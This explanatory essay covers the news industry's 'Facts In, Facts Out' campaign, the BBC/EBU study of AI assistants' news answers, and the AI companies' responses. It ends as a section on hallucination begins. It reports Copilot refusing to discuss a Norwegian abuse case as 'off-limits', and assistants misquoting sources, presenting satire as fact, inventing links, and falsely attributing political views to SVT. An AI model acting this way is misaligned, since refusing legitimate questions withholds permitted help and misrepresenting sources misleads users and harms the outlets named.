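# "Facts In, Facts Out": the news industry's campaign on how AI assistants use the news

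## What the campaign is and how AI assistants use the news

"Facts In, Facts Out" is a campaign by three international media associations: the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), the World Association of News Publishers (WAN-IFRA) and FIPP, which began as a club of magazine publishers. The campaign, announced in November 2025, calls on AI companies to stop distorting news, use it only with permission, show where it came from and negotiate shared standards with the organisations that produce it. It focuses on AI assistants, which are chatbots such as ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity that answer questions in prose, often after searching the web. Someone who asks an assistant about an election or an earthquake gets a finished answer and may never open the reporting behind it.

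The name looks like a reversal of the programmers' saying "garbage in, garbage out". Vincent Peyrègne, chief executive of WAN-IFRA, said in InPublishing's *News providers worldwide extend invitation to join FACTS IN* that if assistants take in facts from trusted news providers, then "facts must come out at the other end". Publishers object both to what AI companies take from them and to what the assistants then make of it. Either problem can occur without the other, since an assistant could garble an article that its maker had paid for, or accurately summarise one that its maker had no permission to use.

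### The three associations and the road to November 2025

The EBU is an alliance of public service media, meaning broadcasters with a public mandate, such as the BBC in Britain or ARD in Germany. The EBU's *Media outlets worldwide join call for AI companies to help protect news* (2025) reports that the alliance has 113 member organisations in 56 countries and 31 associates outside Europe, with a combined audience of more than a billion people. WAN-IFRA represents the press, with a network of 3,000 publishing companies and technology entrepreneurs, and 40 publishers' associations representing 18,000 titles in 120 countries. Magazine publishers founded FIPP in France in 1925 to exchange ideas, and it now also admits other media owners and content creators.

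Among these members, public broadcasters get most of their money from licence fees or public funds, while newspapers and magazines rely mainly on readers and advertisers. All of them benefit from a demand for accuracy, but payment matters more to some than to others, which may be one reason the campaign's wording on money is so soft.

The campaign grew out of research by the BBC. In December 2024 the BBC asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news. It gave them access to its website during the test, Nieman Lab reported, and had its journalists review the answers. According to PPC Land, the BBC reported on 11 February 2025 that just over half of the answers had significant issues. Deborah Turness, then head of BBC News, said the companies behind the assistants were "playing with fire", Press Gazette reported.

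That same month the EBU and the BBC invited other broadcasters to a webinar about taking the research into a second phase. The EBU's *News Integrity in the Age of AI* (2025) shows that the webinar had the same title the lobbying effort would use three months later. So the research and the advocacy shared some organisers from early on, which readers should keep in mind when those organisations cite the research as evidence.

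The advocacy went public on 5 May 2025, when the EBU and WAN-IFRA launched the initiative "News Integrity in the Age of AI" and published five principles at the World News Media Congress in Kraków, Poland. WAN-IFRA's *Media outlets worldwide join call for AI companies to help protect news* (2025) describes the yearly meeting as drawing over 950 editors and executives. FIPP was only an endorser at this stage, alongside broadcasting associations from North America, Latin America and the Asia-Pacific region. Press coverage, such as The Star's *AI developers should counter misinformation and protect fact-based news* (2025), repeated the associations' claim that thousands of media outlets had joined. The figure appears to count the members of the endorsing associations, not outlets that signed individually.

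In the second phase of the research, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries collected answers from the same four assistants between 24 May and 10 June 2025. The EBU launched the resulting report, the BBC and EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), on 22 October at a meeting in Naples. Its main finding was that 45 per cent of the answers had at least one significant issue. In *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), the EBU also announced that it and its members were pressing regulators to enforce existing laws on digital services and media pluralism.

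"Facts In, Facts Out" followed two weeks later, in an announcement that WAN-IFRA dates 6 November 2025. FIPP, previously an endorser, was now a co-leader, and the campaign adopted the initiative's five principles with new wording.

Some accounts wrongly date the launch to January 2026, when the campaign was already two months old. The error arose because a Vatican News article by Alessandro Gisotti did not say when the campaign began, and sites including Nhip Cau Tam Giao (*International media call for transparency from AI companies*, 2026) and Catholic Sabah reposted it on 10 January. Catholic Connect's *International Media Demand AI Giants to Stop Twisting the News* (2026) then rewrote the article under the same date, which made the campaign seem new.

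### The five principles

The May and November versions cover the same five subjects in the same order.

| Subject | May 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | AI companies may use news in "Generative AI models and tools" only "with the authorization of the originator" | "No consent – no content": the same rule, now for "AI tools" |
| Value | Third parties that benefit from "up-to-date, high-quality news content" must fairly recognise its value | "Fair recognition": third parties that use "trusted news content" must recognise its value |
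| Sources | "Accuracy and attribution matter"; the original source must be "apparent and accessible to citizens" | "Accuracy, attribution, provenance"; the original source must be "visible and verifiable" |
| Plurality | Drawing on many news media "will deliver significant benefits for AI-driven tools" | "Plurality and diversity": AI systems "should reflect the diversity of the global news ecosystem" |
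| Dialogue | "We invite technology companies to enter a formal dialogue" on safety, accuracy and transparency | "Transparency and dialogue": companies "must engage openly with media organisations" on the same standards |

The phrase "No consent – no content" caught on, but the demand behind it did not change. The principles further down the list changed more. In May the associations argued for plurality by saying that AI products would improve if they used many outlets. By November they said that AI systems ought to use many outlets whether or not the product benefits. They also changed the line on dialogue from an invitation to a "must". The tone around the principles stayed friendlier than the text. In FIPP's *Join the call for truth in AI with FACTS IN*, Peyrègne calls the campaign "an invitation to collaborate" and says it is not about blame.

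Neither version mentions payment, and "recognise the value" could mean a licence fee or just a credit line. Radiodays Europe's *Facts In, Facts Out*, a write-up of EBU staff's presentation of the campaign to radio broadcasters, paraphrased the phrase as "recognize and compensate", which is probably what most publishers have in mind. Both versions are also vague about consent. Their rule covers every use of an article by an AI tool, without distinguishing between using it to build a model and using it to answer a question. A publisher's refusal affects these two uses differently.

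The campaign asks fairly little of its supporters. A media organisation endorses the principles by writing to the campaign and sending its logo. It can then use talking points from the campaign's website, pass the BBC/EBU report on to its contacts, use a hashtag, and seek talks with regulators and technology companies. Supporters don't have to block AI companies, withhold articles or go to court. The associations are collecting endorsements so that they can show in talks how many outlets support them.

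### What happens to an article

Suppose that on the morning after an earthquake, a broadcaster publishes a report that attributes a toll of at least 1,000 dead to the interior ministry. Three paragraphs down, an aid agency warns that the real toll is probably higher. By evening, the editors have changed the figure to 1,600. (This example resembles one of the broadcasters' shared test questions, which was how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake of March 2025.) AI companies handle such a page in different ways and don't disclose many of the details, but the general process is well known.

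The process starts with a crawler, a program that collects web pages automatically. The crawler requests the page from the broadcaster's server, and other software strips away menus, pictures and advertisements to leave plain text. This copy stays the same until the crawler returns. If the page gave 1,000 dead when the crawler came at nine in the morning, the copy still gives 1,000 even if the broadcaster has since updated the figure. Stripping can also remove signals that readers rely on, such as an "opinion" label, a correction in a side box or the logo of a comedy programme.

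At this stage the publisher can still see some of what happens, because its server logs record every request and the big companies' crawlers usually identify themselves by name, often with one name for training and another for search. The publisher can also declare an opt-out, typically in a file called robots.txt that lists which crawlers may collect which pages. A crawler can ignore the file and still get the page, unless the publisher sets its server to refuse the connection.

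Many of the broadcasters in the BBC/EBU study use technical blocks to keep AI assistants from reaching their content, but they lifted these blocks while collecting the assistants' answers. The results therefore describe what assistants do with public broadcasters' journalism when they can reach it. With the blocks in place, the assistants might have done worse because they lacked good sources, or they might have relied on other outlets and named the broadcasters less often.

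Blocking crawlers does not reliably keep an outlet's work out of AI answers. *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands* (Tobitt, 2026) reported that Perplexity widely cited BBC content even though the BBC blocked its crawlers. Perplexity could have obtained the content from copies on other websites, another company's index, or a crawler under a different name, for example, but the citations alone do not show which.

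Copies are the hardest of these for a publisher to track, as the campaign's own publicity shows. At least two other sites carried the Vatican News article in full, and Catholic Connect published a rewrite. A block on the Vatican's site would not have affected any of them. The rewrite also changed one of the principles. Gisotti's original article said third parties must recognise the *value* of news. Catholic Connect's version said AI companies must *acknowledge* news providers, which sounds like a demand for credit and no longer suggests payment. The rewrite also repeated Gisotti's error of dating the BBC/EBU study to June 2025, four months too early. Both mistakes appeared on the open web before any assistant was involved, but an assistant that drew on the rewrite could repeat them and still represent its source correctly.

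Once a company has the text, it may use it to train a model, which means adjusting the model on an enormous body of text before release. Software cuts the text into short pieces. The model predicts each piece from the ones before it, and the training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right continuation slightly more likely next time. A report on an earthquake leaves only a faint influence on billions of numbers, mixed with the influence of every other account of the same earthquake. The model will probably learn a figure that hundreds of pages repeat, but it may not retain a detail that only one reporter had, and it can easily lose an attribution such as "according to the interior ministry". Passages that recur very often on the web are an exception, and models can sometimes reproduce them almost word for word. When a model answers from training alone, it generally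 has no record of which article a fact came from, so any source it names is also a kind of prediction.

A model's training also ends at a particular date. Radiodays Europe recounts that when Radio France's testers asked an assistant in May 2025 who the Pope was, it named Francis, who had died the month before. Leo XIV had been Pope for weeks. A model whose training ended before that spring would make this mistake, but an out-of-date web page could also have caused it.

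A publisher can tell from its logs that a crawler took a page, but not whether the page survived the AI company's filtering, which model it helped train, or what that model now does with it. Opting out can prevent future collection, but it does not remove an article from a model already trained on it.

**Indexing and retrieval.** Separately, the AI company, or a search engine it works with, may place the text in an index, a catalogue that lets software find pages quickly by their words or by a numerical summary of their meaning. Indexes often hold passages instead of whole articles, so the paragraph with the death toll may be stored apart from the aid agency's warning. If the index belongs to a search engine, the broadcaster's logs record that search engine's crawler but not which assistants use the index.

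Retrieval begins when somebody asks a question. The system first determines whether to search. If it doesn't search, the answer comes from training. If it does, it turns the question into one or more search queries, receives a ranked list of results and gives the model a handful of passages. The answer depends heavily on which passages those are, and the morning version of the earthquake report may rank above the evening one. After the BBC's first test, Turness complained that assistants failed to tell current reporting from archive material, and retrieval is one point where that error can occur. Users have only partial control over the sources. The broadcasters in the later study began each question by asking the assistants to use the broadcaster's own journalism where possible, but the assistants still drew on other publishers.

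Sometimes the system fetches the page live, which leaves a request in the broadcaster's log but not the question that prompted it. No request appears when the system uses a stored copy.

The model writes its reply piece by piece, drawing on the question, the retrieved passages and what it learned in training. It composes new sentences, and no step in the basic process guarantees that a sentence agrees with the passage it draws on. For example, the model can turn "At least 1,000, according to the ministry" into "1,000 people died".

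An answer that Radio France collected from Gemini on 4 June 2025 shows several of these failures. Asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini relied on a segment from a satirical Radio France programme and presented the joke as reporting. The BBC and EBU compared the answer with the broadcaster's transcript, where the line reads "c'était pas un coucou nazi" (roughly, "that wasn't a Nazi hello"). Gemini put the verb into the present tense, added "non, non" at the end and presented the result as a direct quotation. These changes were small, and Gemini did more damage by not labelling the segment as satire, since readers had no way of knowing that the source was a comedian.

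Adding the link is a separate step, and the link can be wrong even when the text is right. Some models insert citation markers as they write, while other systems use separate software to match sentences to pages afterwards. Gemini's answer named Radio France, but the link beside the name led to a video from the *Telegraph*, a British newspaper, that contained none of the information. For another claim, the answer cited a Wikipedia page without linking to it. That page credited "some media outlets" and footnoted a paywalled article in *Le Monde*. A reader trying to find out who originally made the claim would have had to stop there. The toolkit that the BBC and EBU published with their study has separate categories for such faults, including unverifiable sourcing claims and syndicated articles credited to the wrong outlet.

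At a United Nations side event in Geneva in July 2026, Luis Jiménez of the EBU's news arm said that AI companies, by stepping in between newsrooms and audiences, make bylines and editorial principles "invisible to audiences", according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Newsrooms also have trouble seeing how assistants use their work. Radio France knew about the Gemini answer because its own staff had asked the question. Normally an answer appears on one person's screen, and the outlet learns of it only if there is a working link to its site and the person clicks. If an answer misquotes the outlet and links to a competitor, the outlet gets no visit.

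## The campaigners' case

A few weeks before the campaign began, Corbin and Peyrègne (2025) made the case for it at length in *World News Day*. Liz Corbin is the EBU's director of news. Jean Philip De Tender, the EBU's deputy director-general, and Pete Archer, who runs the BBC's generative AI programme, made other parts of the argument in the foreword to the BBC/EBU study.

### The argument

The campaigners' case starts from a change in habits. Archer told Borchardt (2025), in *Q&A with Peter Archer*, that assistants and AI search summaries "are here to stay", and that in two or three years many people might get their news directly from Google or Perplexity. The EBU cited a 2025 Reuters Institute survey in which 7 per cent of online news consumers, and 15 per cent of those under 25, used assistants for news. Advanced Television reported that the overall figure had reached 10 per cent by the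 2026 edition. The EBU also said that assistants were already replacing search engines for many users. The survey figures can't show this, since someone who asks a chatbot about the news once a week may still search every day, but the campaigners' case depends only on the growth in use.

Assistants also alter the news they pass on. Corbin and Peyrègne list "garbled facts, fabricated or misattributed quotes" and reporting paraphrased without credit. They think these errors may do more damage than outrageous deepfakes because they are "subtle, plausible and more likely to mislead". For example, ChatGPT told VRT, the Flemish public broadcaster, that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. According to the source it cited, only 29 of the 219 had enough data for a detailed study, and climate change had intensified 25 of those 29. The numbers in the answer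 came from the source, but a reader would think climate change had intensified about one in nine of the events examined instead of six in seven. Few readers would notice the error. Journalists who took part in the BBC and EBU's study said that checking a single answer could take several hours.

Corbin and Peyrègne expect some readers to object that assistants save time and will improve, and that people can live with a few mistakes. They answer that news is not "a cake recipe or holiday recommendations". They slightly overstate their evidence when they write that half of the answers in the BBC's first test left out important details and made other key errors. The BBC had found that about half had at least one significant issue of some kind.

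The BBC's audience research suggests that people partly blame the outlet named in a bad answer. Answering a question from the Swedish broadcaster SVT, Gemini listed SVT among the critics of the Hungarian politician Viktor Orbán. SVT had not criticised Orbán, and its evaluator called the answer "deeply troubling". A false report of political bias is worse than a wrong date for a public broadcaster, which must serve people of all political views. Assistants also invented links to articles by Norway's NRK that never existed. NRK worried that readers who followed a dead link on a polarising topic might suspect it of quietly deleting the story.

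The campaigners' next claim, about the public as a whole, has the least support of any step in their argument. De Tender said that people who don't know what to trust "end up trusting nothing at all", and that this can deter them from taking part in democracy. Corbin and Peyrègne fear "a society with no common understanding of what's true". One pair of answers in the study suggests how that might happen. When Radio-Canada asked ChatGPT whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war, the answer was that he was, mainly against Canada and Mexico. When VRT asked Perplexity the same question, the answer was that the main target was the European Union. However, these were two different assistants, and each broadcaster had asked for its own reporting to be used where possible. A Canadian and a Belgian newspaper would probably have differed in much the same way. A reader who notices an assistant's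 error might stop trusting everything, but might instead go back to the broadcaster.

The campaigners conclude that whoever takes in facts from the news must pass them on intact. An AI company chooses to use the reporting and benefits from it. It is also the only party in a good position to prevent errors, because the publisher rarely sees the answer and the reader rarely checks it. Archer and De Tender say that AI developers "have not prioritized this issue and must do so now". In this form the argument doesn't depend on copyright, because a company with every legal right to use an article would still owe its users a faithful account of it.

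### How the five principles fit together

Corbin and Peyrègne end their article with five demands that cover the same subjects as the initiative's principles, in much blunter language. One principle is that the value of news should be recognized, while Corbin and Peyrègne write that AI companies "must compensate its creators fairly". They also call unsanctioned scraping theft, which assumes a point of copyright law that AI companies dispute. Their demand for consent mentions only training, whereas the official principle covers any use in an AI tool.

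The demands support one another. A publisher that can't refuse has little to bargain with, so payment depends on consent. Consent depends on transparency, because a publisher can't enforce a refusal without knowing who is using its articles. A working link helps readers catch mistakes by letting them compare the answer with the article. But if the answer is inaccurate, a link or credit hurts the outlet more than no attribution would, because it ties the outlet to a claim it never made.

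The campaign's demands can also conflict. Radio-Canada found that 58 per cent of 108 sources cited by ChatGPT were from Wikipedia. CBC/Radio-Canada is one of several Canadian media organisations suing OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, for copyright infringement. The BBC and EBU say the lawsuit may explain the reliance on Wikipedia, though they don't know. If it does, a publisher that withholds consent may leave users with answers based on weaker sources. Requiring consent could also reduce plurality, because a company that needs permission from every outlet may sign deals with a few large ones and ignore the rest.

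The BBC's first test shows that assistants can misreport news even when they have permission to use it. The BBC had let the assistants into its site, and Archer told Borchardt that the findings showed that "making content available can lead to distortion of that content". An assistant could also take everything without permission and report it perfectly. That might hurt publishers even more, since a reader with a complete and correct answer has less reason to open the article.

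The slogan justifies only some of the campaign's demands. The duty to pass facts on intact is a reason for accuracy and attribution. The demands for consent and payment need a further argument about who controls reporting and who pays for future reporting. Someone can accept the first argument and reject the second, and an AI company may well offer better accuracy in the hope of avoiding consent and payment.

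### What counts as a good answer

If facts must come out intact, someone has to define "intact". Yezza, Fletcher and Verckist (2025), in *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit*, tried to do this for the BBC and the EBU in a guide published alongside the study. They say that a good answer to a news question has four qualities:

- It is accurate, both in its facts and in its quotations.
- It gives the context a reader needs, including the relevant points of view and how certain each claim is.
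- It separates opinion from fact and attributes each opinion to the right person.
- It provides relevant sources for its key claims, which readers can open and check. The authors consider this important because no human editor directly oversees the answer.

The guide then sorts the ways an answer can go wrong into 38 "failure modes" under seven headings.

| Heading | Failure modes | What a good answer does | A failure from the study |
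|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 8 | States current facts correctly and relays sources faithfully | Perplexity said Czech law bans surrogacy, which Czech law doesn't regulate |
| Direct quotes | 4 | Gives the exact words and the right speaker | ChatGPT credited Volodymyr Zelensky with a minister's words |
| Context | 3 | Includes the facts and views without which it would mislead | Copilot cited a debate on China's exports but gave only one side |
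| Opinion and fact | 2 | Marks opinions and attributes them | Copilot presented a Czech politician's praise of NATO as fact |
| Editorialisation | 1 | Keeps the assistant's own judgements apart from its sources' | ChatGPT called Trump's tariff methods "simplistic" and cited RTBF, which hadn't used the word |
| Sourcing | 14 | Cites relevant pages that exist and support the claim | Gemini cited another Gemini answer as a source on Greenland |
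| Operation | 6 | Answers legitimate questions in a suitable tone and language | Copilot called a major Norwegian abuse case "off-limits" |

The EBU's *Workshop* (2025), an invitation to a training session on the guide, presents it as a way for technology companies to evaluate, monitor and improve their assistants, and for newsrooms and researchers to study them. The guide should be useful for that, because a developer can do more with a specific finding, such as "the cited page doesn't contain this claim", than with a complaint that the answer was bad.

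Still, the guide reflects the values of the public broadcasters that produced it, and some of its entries are matters of taste. For instance, an answer can fail by having too many sources or too few. Yezza and colleagues say that deciding which sources have inadequate editorial control is a question of judgement. Their treatment of paywalls is awkward for the campaign's other two associations. The guide counts a citation to a paywalled page as a failure because readers can't easily check it. Many newspapers and magazines depend on subscriptions, so an assistant that credited one of them and linked to the right article could still lose marks. The BBC and EBU concede in the study that a paywalled article may be a high-quality source.

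The guide also has no entry for permission or payment, so an answer built on licensed articles would get the same assessment as an identical one built on scraped articles.

### Gemini's answer to Radio France

Gemini's answer about Elon Musk's alleged Nazi salute is a good example to check against the list, because it has so many faults in two short paragraphs.

Under the guide, quotes should keep the speaker's exact words in their original order, so Gemini's version of the comedian's line counts as an "altered quote" even though the changes are small.

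The segment, "Charline Explodes the Facts", is an "inappropriate category of source", and the guide's example of that fault is satire cited for a factual claim. The answer also fails to signpost opinion, because Gemini never mentioned that the segment was satire. In the BBC and EBU's translation, Gemini did say that Musk "allegedly" gave the salute. Readers could learn from this that the claim was unproven, but not that the speaker was joking. Gemini also repeated the comedian's line about Musk having an erection in his right arm, which is an "inappropriate tone" for a serious question.

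The sourcing is also faulty. The *Telegraph* link doesn't support the claim, and naming Radio France and Wikipedia without linking to either is an "unverifiable sourcing claim". Tracing the source through Wikipedia leads to a paywall, which adds an accessibility problem.

Radio France's evaluator also complained of "zero context, nothing". Gemini repeated a claim that the gesture was one of Musk's appeals to white supremacist, anti-Semitic and conspiracy theorist communities, without saying whose view this was or what anyone had said against it. The answer lacked both facts and viewpoints, which the guide lists separately.

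That comes to nine of the 38 failure modes, but they weren't all independent. Gemini would have avoided the satire, the unmarked opinion and the crude joke if it had picked an ordinary news report. Fixing the altered quotation would probably have required a change to how the model writes, and fixing the wrong link a change to how the system matches sentences to pages.

Radio France had told Gemini to use Radio France sources, which may have pushed the system towards any Radio France material that mentioned the salute. Most users don't give such an instruction. But the instruction can't fully explain this kind of error. When the Dutch broadcaster NOS asked Perplexity the same question and requested NOS sources, Perplexity linked to De Speld, a satirical site, without saying it was satire.

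### When the facts going in are wrong

Even if Gemini had quoted the segment word for word and linked to the right page, the reader would have got a comedian's answer to a factual question. "Facts in, facts out" is true only when the source material is factual, which it sometimes isn't.

News articles go out of date. Copilot told CBC that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden hadn't joined yet. It had accurately cited a 2023 CBC story, but Sweden joined in 2024. Newsrooms can also introduce errors themselves. ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, as calling Trump's measures a "stupid trade war", but his words were "It's a very stupid thing to do". Radio-Canada's evaluator thought the misquotation probably came from several media outlets that had reported that Trudeau denounced a "stupid" trade war.

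The guide counts both as the assistant's errors, which is fair from the reader's point of view. But this standard goes further than the slogan, because an answer must be true and also match its source. If the source is wrong, an assistant that simply relays it will give a false answer. To avoid this, it would have to notice the age of an article, compare several outlets, or tell the reader who reported what and why that may no longer hold. These tasks take editorial judgement, so publishers who object to assistants adding their own slant would be asking them to exercise more of that judgement.

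The campaigners acknowledge that newsrooms make mistakes. Archer told Borchardt that the media industry had made some "pretty high-profile mistakes" with AI, especially in the first 12 to 18 months after ChatGPT's launch, when excitement sometimes outpaced responsible use. This was still a problem in September 2026, when *Press Gazette launches newsroom tool to stop AI fakes before publication* (Ponsford, 2026) announced a product meant to keep publishers from running misleading AI-generated content. If such content gets into a news story, an assistant can repeat it and attribute it to a trusted outlet.

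The BBC/EBU study can't show how often newsrooms make comparable mistakes, because its journalists rated assistants' answers but didn't apply the same tests to a matching sample of news articles. The BBC and EBU say that all media organisations make "occasional errors" of this type, but they don't estimate how often.

They reply that news organisations have "robust processes to identify, acknowledge and correct those errors", and that AI assistants need the same accountability. For example, one of the BBC's own questions concerned Peter Sullivan, a British man whose murder conviction a court quashed after he had spent more than 38 years in prison. ChatGPT said that Merseyside Police had reopened the investigation after his exoneration, but according to the BBC article it cited, the new investigation had begun while the appeal was still under way. The BBC's evaluator considered this unfair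 to the police and said it "would lead to an editorial complaint". If a BBC journalist had written the sentence, the police could have complained about it, and the BBC could have corrected the article for later readers. But ChatGPT's sentence appeared in a private answer, so the police would probably never have seen it, and the next person to ask might have got different wording.

This is a good reply, and it moves the argument from error to accountability, where the campaigners have a stronger case. But many people who read the original article never see the correction, and a stored copy used by an assistant may not include it either. AI companies also have an advantage over newsrooms, because one improvement to an assistant can prevent the same kind of error in millions of later answers. However, the user who got the bad answer isn't told it was wrong. The foreword to the study calls on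 AI developers to publish their results regularly, by language and by market, which would at least give outsiders a way to hold them accountable.

### Voluntary standards or law

The campaigners look to both industry and regulators to impose this accountability. Archer and De Tender write in the foreword that "industry-led solutions are preferable", and in the same sentence they want policymakers and regulators to consider urgently how to improve the news content in assistants. The campaign itself relies on persuasion. Corbin told FIPP that if enough organisations endorsed it, "we hope the AI companies will address the problem urgently". Yet the EBU was already pressing regulators to enforce existing laws. Deutsche Welle, which took part in the research, went further in its release on the BBC and EBU study, saying it was "high-time for political regulation" and for creators to get a fair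 share of the returns from their content.

These positions are compatible, since the prospect of regulation gives companies a reason to negotiate. But in 2026 the EBU called more and more openly for regulation. The EBU (2026) reported that in March broadcasters urged the European Commission to designate virtual assistants as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that places extra duties on the most powerful platforms. ACT's *European Broadcasting Associations' Statement on Connected TVs & Virtual Assistants* describes a "regulatory void" that lets AI assistants control access to media through phones, smart speakers and car radios. By July the EBU was calling for "enforceable accountability" on the accuracy of AI-generated news.

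Some of what the EBU wants would directly benefit its members. In VideoWeek (2026), its head, Noel Curran, argued for "prominence obligations" that cover AI interfaces. Britain already places such obligations on makers of connected televisions, who must keep public broadcasters' services easy to find. The foreword to the study also asks that trusted public service content be given prominence. The evaluators often found assistants relying on poor sources, which is an argument for such rules. But they are hard to reconcile with the campaign's fourth principle, that AI systems should reflect the diversity of the world's news, because an assistant that must favour public broadcasters has less room for other news sources.

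The EBU is less keen on rules for its own members' use of AI. In June 2026 it joined private broadcasters in objecting to draft guidelines on the transparency duties in the EU's AI Act. According to the EBU's *European media call on the Commission to refrain from unhelpful labelling obligations* (2026), the draft defined "deepfake" so broadly that it would lead to "systematic over-labelling of trusted media content". A broadcaster can consistently oppose such labels while labelling its use of AI wherever the audience might be materially misled, as Archer had told Borchardt the BBC does. But the EBU is asking regulators to trust broadcasters to judge when AI might mislead their audiences, and AI companies could ask for the same trust.

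## The AI companies' case

The four companies whose assistants the broadcasters tested have said little publicly about the results, and none appears to have responded to the campaign itself. Readers have to piece together the companies' side from short press statements, a court filing, a policy paper and some research by OpenAI staff.

### What the companies have said

OpenAI gave the fullest reply when the BBC published its first test in February 2025. A spokesperson said the company helped 300 million weekly ChatGPT users find good content through "summaries, quotes, clear links, and attribution". The spokesperson added that OpenAI had worked with partners to make citations more accurate, and that publishers could influence how they appear in ChatGPT's search results by setting rules for its search crawler, OAI-SearchBot. OpenAI didn't dispute the BBC's figures or discuss particular errors.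 The BBC also approached Google, Microsoft and Perplexity, but its report includes no reply from them.

The companies said even less about the larger study in October. Reuters asked them for comment, but its story in The Express Tribune (2025) gives only their earlier positions. Google had said on its website that it welcomed feedback on Gemini. OpenAI and Microsoft had said they were working on hallucinations, which are false statements that a model makes up. DW's *AI chatbots fail at accurate news, major study reveals* (2025) reused OpenAI's statement from February.

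Perplexity's website put the factual accuracy of one "Deep Research" mode at 93.9 per cent, according to The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds*. The broadcasters tested Perplexity's free default version, and their journalists found no accuracy problems in 366 of its 681 answers (54 per cent) and significant problems in 111 (16 per cent). Both sets of figures could be right because they come from different products and different questions, but the higher figure isn't much use to someone using the free version.

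The companies may have said more in private. The BBC and EBU write that the EBU was talking to big technology companies on behalf of its members, who already worked closely with many AI developers. But Liz Corbin told FIPP that AI was not yet a reliable source of news and that the AI industry "is not making that a priority".

### Products that change faster than tests

The companies' best objection to the study is probably its age. The broadcasters collected the assistants' answers in May and June 2025. By mid-October, before the study came out, OpenAI had moved free ChatGPT users from GPT-4o to a version of GPT-5. The broadcasters tested free versions because most people probably use them, but they concede that the paid versions had developed faster.

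The BBC's own results also improved between its two rounds, from 51 to 37 per cent of answers with a significant issue. It had switched from paid to free versions of three of the four assistants, so these figures might understate the progress. But the second round had fewer questions about fast-moving stories, which assistants are known to struggle with, because the organisers had to fix the shared questions further in advance.

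The campaigners accept that tests go out of date, and they want more testing. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. This will be hard with the current method, because 271 journalists had to review the answers by hand. The BBC and EBU also argue that a lower error rate creates a danger of its own, because people may trust assistants more, and a single false report about a conflict or a health scare can still do a lot of damage.

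The companies could greatly strengthen their objection by publishing the regular results the campaigners have asked for. They are in a better position than any broadcaster to rerun a test after each update.

### Links to publishers

OpenAI's figure of 300 million counts people who use ChatGPT, so publishers can't tell from it how many of those people went on to open a news site.

Links became more common between the BBC's two tests. In the first, 25 answers had no direct link to a source, compared with only one in the second. But few readers may follow the links. Analysts at SVT thought that none of the assistants put sources "front and centre", and that in product design this amounts to discouraging people from checking them. Readers may well open none of the links when the list is long. Perplexity attached 19 to an answer for Norway's NRK about the Myanmar earthquake and referred to only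 three of them in the text.

Publishers say they are losing visitors, and Ponsford (2025) blames AI companies in the headline *AI companies steal publisher traffic then undermine trust by getting answers wrong*. OpenAI could respond with figures on how often users click, which its February statements did not include.

### Blocked crawlers

Many publishers block AI crawlers, which leaves the assistants with Wikipedia, copied articles and weaker websites. A company could also argue, then, that these publishers contribute to the poor sourcing they complain about. None of the companies makes this argument outright in its reply to the two studies, but OpenAI comes close when it points publishers to the controls for OAI-SearchBot. A publisher that allows a search crawler and blocks a training crawler can, at least in principle, appear in answers without helping to build the model.

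This is plausible for everyday use, but it can't explain most of the errors in the tests, because the BBC and the other broadcasters had lifted their blocks. The later study's organisers also favoured questions that many of the broadcasters had already covered.

Assistants made mistakes even when they had a suitable source. The BBC and EBU found that 15 per cent of answers that drew on a participating broadcaster's content misrepresented it with significant inaccuracies. For example, ChatGPT told the Swiss broadcaster SRF that the European Union had repeatedly raised concerns about the rule of law in Hungary, but the SRF article it cited said the EU was reluctant to criticise Hungary. When Germany's ZDF asked about Elon Musk's alleged Nazi salute, Copilot cited a photo gallery that didn't specifically address the question and ignored ZDF reports that gave the relevant context.

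The companies still have a partial answer. Lifting a block for a few weeks helps a system that fetches pages live, but an index may take longer to fill, and a model already trained without the articles won't change. Other publishers' blocks presumably stayed in place too, which might account for some of the poor sources. For example, ChatGPT and Copilot both answered Czech Radio's questions using a Czech website that the Czech army's secret service had designated as spreading Russian disinformation. The study didn't compare answers to the same questions with the blocks on and off, so it can't show how much the blocks matter.

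Publishers also doubt that AI companies respect their refusals. *Google accepts need for 'new value exchange' with publishers* (Brooker, 2026) reports that a Google policy paper said developers should let website owners use robots.txt to keep their content out of "model development". This recommendation covers training but not retrieval. Brooker also reports that an industry executive had seen AI companies ignore such files and scrape his site more than 12 million times in three months.

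### Facts that nobody owns

Defending itself in court against news organisations, Perplexity has argued that "neither facts nor ideas can be owned by authors", as Bloomberg Government's *News Outlets’ Perplexity AI Suits Strike at Existential Threat* reports. Perplexity says it doesn't copy the wording that copyright protects, and that it directs users to the original.

The AI companies are right that copyright generally doesn't protect facts, such as the death toll of an earthquake, and newspapers benefit from this every day when they report what a rival has found. The campaign's slogan is a little unfortunate here, since facts are the part of an article that a publisher has the weakest claim to.

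The publishers suing Perplexity reply that its summaries are an economic replacement for their product. The campaigners' demand for accuracy would still apply if Perplexity won, but copyright and accuracy are connected in practice, because an assistant that avoids copying has to reword, and rewording can change the meaning. ChatGPT told Spain's RTVE that the French politician Jordan Bardella lacked "experience", while its source suggested that he lacked "preparation". RTVE called this "a very relevant nuance". Assistants also sometimes copy the original wording. NPR, the American public broadcaster, complained that Perplexity failed to put quotation marks around direct quotes, and said this could count as plagiarism.

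### The appeal of a direct answer

People use assistants because a direct answer is convenient, and the companies can fairly say that publishers underrate this. Deutsche Welle's evaluators found the answers from all four assistants clear and easy to read, though they warned that this could "lull you into a false sense of security". BBC research found that just over a third of British adults completely trust AI to summarise information accurately, rising to almost half among those under 35. The popularity of assistants is good evidence that they are convenient, but many users may think they are more accurate than they are.

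The broadcasters want direct answers too. They objected when Copilot refused to discuss a major Norwegian abuse case, and also to confident answers where an honest reply would have been "we don't know". To meet both demands, an assistant would have to detect when its answer was likely to be wrong. Research from OpenAI helps to explain why assistants are bad at this.

### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models' false statements have ordinary statistical causes, and that the way developers test models makes the problem worse. Three of the four people who wrote it work at OpenAI.

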